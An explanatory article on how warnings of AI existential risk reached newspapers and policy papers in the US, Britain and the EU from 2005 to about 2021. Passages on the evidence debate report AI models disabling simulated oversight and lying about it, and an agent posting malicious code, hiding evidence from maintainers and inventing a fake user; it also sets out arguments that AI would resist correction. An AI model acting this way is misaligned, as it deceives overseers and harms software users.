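# How the idea that AI could end humanity reached the news and governments in the United States and Europe

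## What the claim is and what counts as its spread

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The worry is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in England, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced versions of it. From the mid-2000s the subject was mainly the concern of a few institutes, online forums and donors. It has since reached newspapers, parliaments and draft laws. To trace that movement, one needs to know what the claim's holders believe, who disputes it, and what would count as evidence that it had spread, but not whether it is true.

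### The claim and the reasoning behind it

"Existential" risk is narrower than "catastrophic" risk, which means very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. Laws usually refer to catastrophe. Writers on both sides blur the terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as apparent synonyms. It also reports that the AI executive Aidan Gomez did much the same while criticising the worry.

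The claim takes several forms. In the misuse form, people use AI to do the damage, above all by making biological or chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known.

In the loss-of-control form of the claim, people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, described the extreme case in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He used "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military, Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. Christiano distinguished takeover from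 extinction, but thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after.

Runaway self-improvement is mostly a reason to expect loss of control sooner. I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it each time. A few rounds of this might produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, before anyone had time to react.

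In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, the argument for this claim starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, sees a version of this problem in modern training, where developers reward a system for answers that people like, which does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. The next step is what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal makes certain intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and protecting the final goal from change. People who notice a fault and try to fix it may therefore meet resistance, and if the system is by then far more intelligent than they are, it could anticipate their attempts. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field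 (2026) reported that Hinton compared this to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.

A simpler version of the argument leaves out most of this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the four premises of Alex Flint's 2021 essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, uncoordinated deployment for profit adds to that danger, and prudence therefore calls for precaution.

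Any step in the longer chain could fail. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them with enough access to do harm. Some experts consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain these capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

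People in the field often give a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). This is one well-placed person's judgement, and it can't be compared directly with someone else's figure for extinction by 2100 because the outcome and the period are different.

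### The charge of speculation

The main objection is that all of this is speculative. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes it bluntly, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument down into premises. He holds that a claim nobody can test or falsify is closer to religion than to science, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He adds that the scenarios contradict themselves, since they imagine a machine able to destroy the world yet so limited that a code bug or blind rule-following could derail it.

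Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) brought the objection to the academic literature in *AI going rogue?*. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly journals, for work joining AI to terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 items, of which 45 were duplicates. They read the abstracts of the remaining 188 and kept 110. At least two of the three then read each paper using a common coding sheet, and they dropped another 29 as off topic, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers.

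Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed treated AI and humans as competitors. A considerable proportion tied the danger to machines becoming conscious or sentient, which was usually assumed without argument. Artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches people across most tasks, was poorly defined. Probabilities and dates were common. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another estimated that a roughly 0.05% risk of catastrophe would remain if developers built on language models. The reviewers thought such numbers made guesses look precise. Almost no paper discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure or politics on which any such future would depend. The reviewers concluded that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible paths that policymakers should put first.

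The review documents weak reasoning in a good part of the journal literature, but it doesn't show how common each weakness is, because it refers to "many" papers or "a considerable proportion" and seldom gives counts. Its sample also leaves out the books, blog posts and commentaries in which much of this debate takes place, and the review acknowledges that critics, too, seem to publish outside the two indexes. Its point about consciousness doesn't address the more careful versions of the argument. Bengio and colleagues define deception, planning and the other relevant capabilities purely by what a system does, without assuming anything about inner experience. The complaint about missing material conditions is stronger, especially against claims of runaway self-improvement. In one of the few exceptions in the sample, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that any such growth would run into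 resource limits and the laws of physics.

People who hold the claim reply, first, that evidence has begun to appear. Bengio said in February 2026, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year." The international report he was launching describes laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues also judged that the systems of that date could not yet cause a loss of control. By November Christiano spoke of "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". His example in Toronto was an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, hid the evidence when human maintainers got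 in its way, and invented a second user to vouch for the code.

A separate reply is that the risk is uncertain but too much is at stake to dismiss it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may lock in useless rules if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio feared that the world could "collectively sleepwalk – even race" into a catastrophe that many people knew was possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This analogy shows that a strange-sounding risk can be real, but gives no reason to think that this one is.

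In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded how well each of 19 recent experimental studies supported eight properties that would make loss of control possible. They rated six of the properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, "speculative", and found that the evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its laboratory result to hold in ordinary use. "Weakly plausible" is a grade of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and Uuk and colleagues insist that weak evidence does not justify inaction.

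Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger, so they might have been expected to rate the evidence higher than they did. But they cover systems only up to mid-2025, and Bengio and colleagues reached a different view on situational awareness, reporting that leading models had begun to show it reliably in tests.

### The AI safety community and its neighbours

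The AI safety community consists of the researchers, institutes, donors and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) notes that a plain reading of "AI safety" would include every effort to reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, privacy and surveillance. In practice, many people in the field reserve the term for catastrophic harm from future systems. The main reason given for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where they discuss technical work, is that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

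Most researchers who study AI's present harms belong to a separate community, which has its own conferences and goes by the labels fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the two communities to merge and politicians to hear from both. They are still separate, so when a minister takes advice on racial bias in facial recognition, that does not count as influence by the AI safety community, even if the resulting document has "safety" in its title.

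American policy texts differ widely in what they mean by AI safety. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and major financial damage.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, was an early source of money and staff for the community. Preventing extinction appeals to the movement because, if extinction means losing everyone who might ever be born, even a slight reduction in its probability looks like an enormous gain. Giving people in the far future this kind of weight is called longtermism. Bareis and colleagues found it in the background of parts of their sample and call it a questionable ethical framework. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became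 the largest funder of AI safety work, mainly with money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

The claim's link to effective altruism does not make it a doctrine of that movement. Wiener published his warning in 1960, long before the movement existed, and someone who expects an AI takeover within three years can be alarmed without any theory about distant generations.

### How to tell whether it has spread

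The simplest measure of spread in the news is the number of articles that mention the risk. That number alone is misleading because coverage of AI as a whole has grown, so a second measure is the risk's share of all AI coverage. A third is who gets quoted. Researchers measure these through content analysis, which means coding a sample of texts by fixed rules and counting the results.

The Toronto lectures show why all of these are needed. Field's article for Forbes Australia, Wells's newsletter and Newsweek's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) appeared within three days of one another. A count of articles would record three items, but all three relay the same lecturer, and Field quotes no sceptic. The coding rules also matter, because a coder who reads headlines would record a different claim from one who reads quotations. Wells's subheading was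 "AI will probably kill most of us", but in the opening of the lecture, as Wells quoted it, the lecturer described the risk of takeover as high and many deaths as reasonably likely if a takeover happened.

For policy, four signs can show that officials relied on the AI safety community:

- Advice sought: in October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the European Commission's working groups on a code of practice for general-purpose AI.
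- Staff placed: Christiano served as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, one of several government bodies that test advanced models and advise ministers or agencies.
- Proposals adopted in official text: the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, helped to draft SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed.
- Work commissioned or taken into government: governments commissioned the international report, and the UK AI Security Institute supplies part of its secretariat.

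These signs vary in strength. Officials take advice from many people and ignore much of it. The international report makes no policy recommendations. Its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics of extinction warnings, so even commissioned work may contain several views. Reliance also does not show whose interests a policy serves. Some critics say extinction talk helps AI companies, even to the point of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. Others say it distracts from present harms.

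A mention is weaker evidence than any of the four signs, because people also mention ideas they reject. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI summit opened at Bletchley Park. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" A keyword search would count the remark as talk of existential risk, but Wang reasonably reads it as a challenge to the summit's focus on that risk. Even a sympathetic mention may not lead to anything. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023, her source was clear, but the phrase alone didn't show what she believed or what the Commission would do.

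Similar wording without quotation is even weaker evidence that one text took the claim from another. Both may draw on an earlier source, and many writers since Wiener have expressed fears of losing control over machines. The same words can also mean different things. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice lists loss of control as one such risk. But the international report uses "systemic risks" for effects on jobs and human autonomy, and classifies loss of control under malfunctions.

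Showing influence therefore requires a dated proposal, a person who carried it, and a draft that changed afterwards. It also requires evidence of what that person actually thought. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen's and the investor Peter Thiel's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking, yet Andreessen regards that agenda as unfounded speculation.

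## How the warning first reached newspapers, 2005 to 2017

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its first money was a small part of a gift of over £70 million, then the largest in the university's history, from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that this money paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. In those years they worked mostly on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI became a main subject only around 2010. Anders Sandberg, an early recruit, traces the change in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) to a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book.

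The institute reached an online audience well before newspapers paid it much attention. Its group blog, Overcoming Bias, opened in November 2006 and later gave rise to LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. The earliest British article in Brigitte Nerlich's survey of a news database, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), ran in the Daily Telegraph on 23 October 2007 under a headline that began "We will have the power of the gods". It previewed a BBC series in which the physicist Michio Kaku looked forward to mastering matter, life and intelligence. Kaku's guests included Bostrom, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but the tone was excited rather than alarmed.

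### Cambridge and the Terminator

The second British institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. The philosopher Huw Price shared the cab with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who thought he was about as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price later told the story in a New York Times essay, which the centre reprinted as *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. Tallinn gave a public lecture in Cambridge in February 2012, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, he, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees agreed there to set up the centre.

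In a University of Cambridge press release that November, Price said that such ideas can seem like science fiction, and that it would be an additional danger if this kept them out of "serious" investigation. He hoped Cambridge would give them "prominence and academic respectability".

The planned Cambridge centre received prominent coverage at once. BBC News illustrated *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* with a picture of the robot from the Terminator films. By 27 November, news agencies had carried the Daily Mail's story about a centre for "terminator studies" to India, where Millennium Post published it as *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012). In the United States, Fox News ran *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*. The Associated Press report was calmer. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Hui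 (2012) asked whether machines taking over was "just the stuff of science fiction" and reported that the Cambridge group thought the question deserved serious study.

A LessWrong reader checked 16 of the stories linked in the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). Eight carried a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist had no Terminator picture and no mention of Arnold Schwarzenegger or of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The tally was informal and drew on links chosen by forum members, but it is consistent with the headlines.

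The films also misrepresented the argument. Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films, is hostile to people. In the press release, Price gave the example of gorillas, which people are driving towards extinction without hostility, simply by controlling the gorillas' environment to suit human purposes. Fox News did convey some of this below its Terminator headline, quoting Price on handing the planet to intelligences "simply indifferent to us".

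A project manager at the Oxford institute explained in the same LessWrong thread that the founders had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign. The centre had no employees yet and was still looking for seed money. The first large wave of press coverage therefore followed an announcement by three well-connected people, not new research. The project manager disliked some of the coverage but thought it was good that the term "existential risk" was reaching the public at all.

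### Famous names, 2014 and 2015

In 2014 a film again helped the warning reach newspapers, this time because scientists used it to introduce their argument. On 1 May the Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They opened with a new Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine, and warned that dismissing such machines as fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

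The four argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. A machine that surpassed people could set off the runaway self-improvement Good had described, and might then out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons nobody understood. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can. They added that people would prepare if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, yet hardly anyone was preparing for AI. They asked for research but did not propose any new law.

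The headline named only Hawking, although Russell had co-written a standard AI textbook. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the new centre's advisory board (University of Cambridge, 2014), so not all four were outsiders who had come upon the danger independently. The article listed that centre and Bostrom's institute among the few places doing serious work on the problem. Later that year Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The line still appeared two years later in Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016).

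Bostrom's chapter, which had grown into a book, also came out in 2014, as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and became a bestseller. Slate ran an excerpt under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", according to a MetaFilter thread, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014). Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, praised the book. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject, Ough reports. In a blog post of early 2015, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI, so some of the people warning about the technology were now also building it. The Financial Times presented the company, which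 had announced $1 billion of backing, as a response to its founders' worries.

Musk's warnings were the most quotable. In 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and he also called it "our biggest existential threat". Bostrom used a similar image when he compared humanity, facing an intelligence explosion, to small children playing with a bomb, which Tim Adams quoted in the Guardian in 2016. The bomb is useful to editors because it conveys the scale of the feared harm without explaining how machine learning works. Nerlich asks whether it is the right metaphor. It fits the size of the danger better than its cause, because a bomb has no goals and Bostrom worries about a system that pursues them.

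The fame of the people giving the warning also did much to bring it into the news. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* introduced Tegmark as a man whom Gates, Musk and Hawking had "joined in the headlines". Hawking was a cosmologist and Musk ran car and rocket companies, so neither had special authority on AI, but the press covered them whatever they talked about.

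### The first conference and the open letter

Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark and the Harvard student Viktoriya Krakovna started the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 the institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. Tegmark later wrote that the aim was to move the conversation "from worrying to working" by agreeing on research projects that could begin right away. SuperSummary's study guide to his 2017 book, *Life 3.0*, describes the high point as the announcement of a donation from Musk, which The Verge put at $10 million.

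The same month, the institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, signed by Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial. They did not ask for a ban or pause, and they referred to what might go wrong as "pitfalls". This mild wording made the letter easy to sign for researchers who would never have signed a prediction of extinction, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many of them feared extinction.

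In July 2015, more than 1,000 scientists, including Hawking, signed a second letter warning of a military AI arms race and calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. The two letters are easily confused. In an account of 2015, Nerlich places the July letter at the start of the year and leaves out the January one.

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million for a centre on AI and the future of humanity, as the university announced in *The future of intelligence* (2015). Hawking spoke at the opening and seemed to credit the 2014 call for research, saying he was "very glad that someone was listening to me", according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23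 principles for AI research.

### Counting the articles

Nerlich, who studies language and science at the University of Nottingham, is the only researcher to have traced this coverage as a single story. On 8 June 2023 she searched the Nexis database for "'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence'". She found over 2,000 English-language articles published since 2005, and the number rose clearly from around 2017. Restricting the search to British newspapers left about 200, or roughly a dozen a year from 2007. She read these to see who was speaking and what they said.

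| Period | Names that stand out in the British articles | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Kurzweil, Bostrom | Kaku's television series |
| 2012 | Rees, Price, Tallinn | The new Cambridge centre |
| 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek | The film *Transcendence* |
| 2015–2017 | Musk, with Rees, Bostrom and Hawking | Warnings, weapons letters, OpenAI |
| 2018 | 26 experts, some from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI | A report on malicious uses of AI |
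| 2020 | Toby Ord of Bostrom's institute | His book *The Precipice* |
| 2022 | Rees | New books |
| 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Altman | ChatGPT, Hinton's exit from Google, public letters |

Kurzweil does not appear in the coverage after 2007, while Bostrom appears throughout. Until 2022, most of the people named repeatedly belonged to the two British institutes or their circle of advisers and donors. Someone who read the warning in several newspapers over those years was probably hearing from the same few people.

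Ord and Rees disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Ord rated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above that from climate change. Rees, whose name and centre dominated the coverage for some time after 2012, told the Sunday Telegraph in 2022 that people were "more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence". In June 2023 he said that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not end humanity. Articles reporting any of these views count equally as hits.

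The survey is a blog post, and Nerlich says it only scratches the surface. It doesn't give the total number of articles about AI, so it can't show whether the warning's share of AI coverage rose. Its search could also count an article that mentioned AI in one paragraph and the existential risk of climate change in another.

The search phrase "existential risk" is also part of the Cambridge centre's name, so once the centre existed, any article that named it and mentioned AI became a hit, whatever it said. The Independent article of May 2014, for example, uses the words only in the centre's name. But Hawking's "end of the human race" and Musk's "existential threat" would not match on their own. The figures are good evidence that the phrase had entered the British press by 2012 and became much more common after about 2017, but they don't measure how prominent the fear of extinction was in newspaper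 coverage of AI.

### What AI researchers said against it

The most common objection from within the field was that the danger was too distant to work on. Brooks, who had appeared with Bostrom in Kaku's series, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress in one part of the field with the much larger task of building a machine with a will of its own. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

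Nigel Shadbolt, a British AI researcher, argued in the Guardian in January 2015 that simple programs running at huge scale could become an existential risk without any capacity for reflection, much as Ebola and HIV do harm without thinking. Nerlich calls him "a lone voice" in increasingly alarmist coverage. Her search for the phrase "existential risk" may exaggerate his isolation, because people who think the danger is imaginary have less reason to use the phrase.

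Philosophers also objected. WGBH's January 2015 commentary *The Ethics of the Singularity* dismissed the subject as fantasy, arguing that nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba. Agar (2016) was more careful in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. He granted that AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but separated those that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot. He denied that Bostrom had given good reason to delay progress in AI.

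Tegmark answered a list of objections in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). One was that AI is not malevolent, and he replied that people who build a hydroelectric dam do not hate the ants whose hill it floods. Another was that the people who worry about AI do not understand computers, and he replied that AI researchers at a recent conference had laughed at this claim. The first reply answers the objection, but the second shows only that some researchers shared his concern. Neither addresses Brooks's and Ng's point that dangerous AI is a long way off.

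In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that he had asked about timing, not danger, and that a researcher who answered "more than 25 years" might still want work on the problem to start immediately.

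## First government papers and new policy institutes, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 Etzioni opened a series of public White House workshops on AI by arguing that there would be ample time to deal with general AI later, the Future of Life Institute reported. Over the next five years the White House, the European Parliament, the House of Lords and the British government each published a paper with at least a sentence on machines that surpass people. All four papers came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

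### The White House, October 2016

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the Obama administration's conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council gave superintelligence about half a page, in which it described runaway self-improvement by AI that could leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It traced the idea to science fiction and to recent remarks by "some influential industry leaders", and judged that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

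Without denying the risk, the council reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It wanted the government to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and pay for some research on longer-term problems. This argument depends on general AI being a long way off. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, although in a footnote it put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. If the early dates were right, a government that feared superintelligence would soon need to act differently from one that did not.

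Some of the evidence the council gave for distrusting forecasts of superintelligence came from people in the AI safety community who worried about it. The council cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. It also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, whose lead author, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Bostrom's institute. Most of those forecasters had expected general AI within 20 years, no matter when they were writing.

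The report recommended that a federal subcommittee track milestones in AI and report to senior officials, that the government monitor progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when a milestone seemed close. It also noted that monitoring would get harder if competition made companies more secretive.

The administration had asked the public for comments and received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 and that by then worked on the dangers of advanced AI, sent one of them and collected excerpts from others. In MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), Bostrom's institute offers four "shovel ready" research topics:

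- keeping a system on course when people can rarely check its work;
- removing its incentive to resist being interrupted;
- stopping it from satisfying the letter of its objective in destructive ways;
- working out what people want from how they behave.

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI also suggested public funding for research on making AI share its users' values. None of these excerpts contained a request for a limit on AI development.

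Other respondents wanted the government to leave the subject alone. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a mistaken belief that machines could acquire a will of their own. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that AI was "unlikely to herald the end times" and that officials should not present a speculative risk as a known one. The main American AI association reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. But it also wanted public money for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting how fast automated systems may make decisions in some settings. Warnings also came from outside the safety community. A respondent from Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

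MIRI called the council's report "very promising", which shows how little the community then hoped for from government. But in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016) of the University of Wisconsin objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

Obama told Wired that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general AI was approaching, and mentioned that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk". But he expected that if general AI came at all, people would see it coming over three to five decades, so a later generation could work out what to do.

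That December, the White House published the one follow-up the council had promised, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which was about jobs. The administration left office a month later, so the advice to watch for milestones passed to its successor.

### The sentence the European Parliament dropped

Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, was at first much blunter than the White House. On 31 May 2016 she gave the legal affairs committee her draft of the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). In one of its opening clauses, she warned that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and that, if nobody prepared, humanity might lose control of its creation and perhaps also lose the ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

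By January 2017, when the committee finished the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), it had cut this warning to a possibility that AI could surpass human intellect "in the long-term", with no mention of control, destiny or survival. It had also removed Delvaux's hope of "virtually unbounded prosperity", which suggests that it was trimming grand predictions of both harm and benefit. On 16 February the full Parliament adopted the shortened clause unchanged in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

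The requests to the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, changed in the opposite direction. Delvaux had asked for research with quick checks on what the real risks were. The committee changed this to research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities", and added that people must have control over intelligent machines "at all times". That demand looks like a response to the fear of losing control when read alongside the deleted clause. But the same paragraph deals with robots replacing people and with children and elderly people becoming attached to robots, so the members who voted for it may have been thinking of care homes rather than superintelligence.

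The resolution covered many subjects, including the registration of robots, a code of conduct for engineers, and who should pay when a robot causes damage. It did not bind the Commission. Delvaux had called for an EU agency for robotics and AI, but the adopted text only asked the Commission to consider one. The Commission did not create the agency, and it proposed its AI Act in April 2021.

### Britain in 2018 and 2021

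The thirteen members of a House of Lords committee spent much longer on AI. They received 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses, and visited the AI company DeepMind and the Leverhulme centre in Cambridge, whose opening Hawking had attended. In their report, *AI in the UK* (2018), they wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed AI's real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They meant risks such as biased data, lost jobs and the power of large technology companies. They also wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, citing only the written evidence of the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

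The committee still used the safety community's work on other subjects. It cited a warning about automated scam emails from the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Bostrom's institute, its Cambridge counterpart and others. It also relied on an essay by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for the history of AI forecasting. Counting these citations as influence would miss that the committee had set aside the community's best-known claim. Within days, The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) complained about that omission, asking sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines.

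Ministers accepted the committee's view that existing regulators should handle AI and that a general AI law would be inappropriate "at this stage". The committee had also wanted a global summit to agree norms for AI. Britain held an AI summit in 2023, but it focused on the kind of danger the committee had played down.

The UK government's tone had changed by September 2021, when its *National AI Strategy* said that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes such AI would bring. "Non-aligned" is a term from the AI safety community, and nothing like it appears in the passages on superintelligence from Washington, Strasbourg or the Lords. Its use shows that someone involved in the drafting knew the literature, but not who that was or how many colleagues agreed.

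The strategy also committed the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinating work across departments to assess long-term AI safety, including how much technical expertise the government had. It said officials would also work with defence and security bodies and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". These commitments were the last two of ten actions on governing AI, in a strategy mostly about economic growth, and neither had a deadline or a budget.

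This still went further than the White House had in 2016, because a named office now had the job of assessing the risk, though not of regulating it. The strategy promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022, but the government did not publish it until March 2023. Britain had no government body for testing advanced models until later that year.

### Institutes built to give advice

The older institutes could give evidence when asked. A House of Lords committee on risk planning, for instance, invited Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme centre to a session on technology. Such a session gives a researcher an hour or two with politicians. Between 2018 and 2021, people in and around the safety community set up organisations that worked mainly on policy.

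The first of the new policy institutes, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began in 2018 as a programme within Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who had objected to Etzioni's survey, led it. The centre became independent in 2021, with Open Philanthropy among its main funders. Its researchers study how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and its fellowships train newcomers to the field so that government departments and companies can hire specialists.

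Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019 to supply officials with analysis of AI and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). For comparison, the National Science and Technology Council estimated that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in a colleague from CSET. The Horizon fellowships later made such moves routine by placing specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

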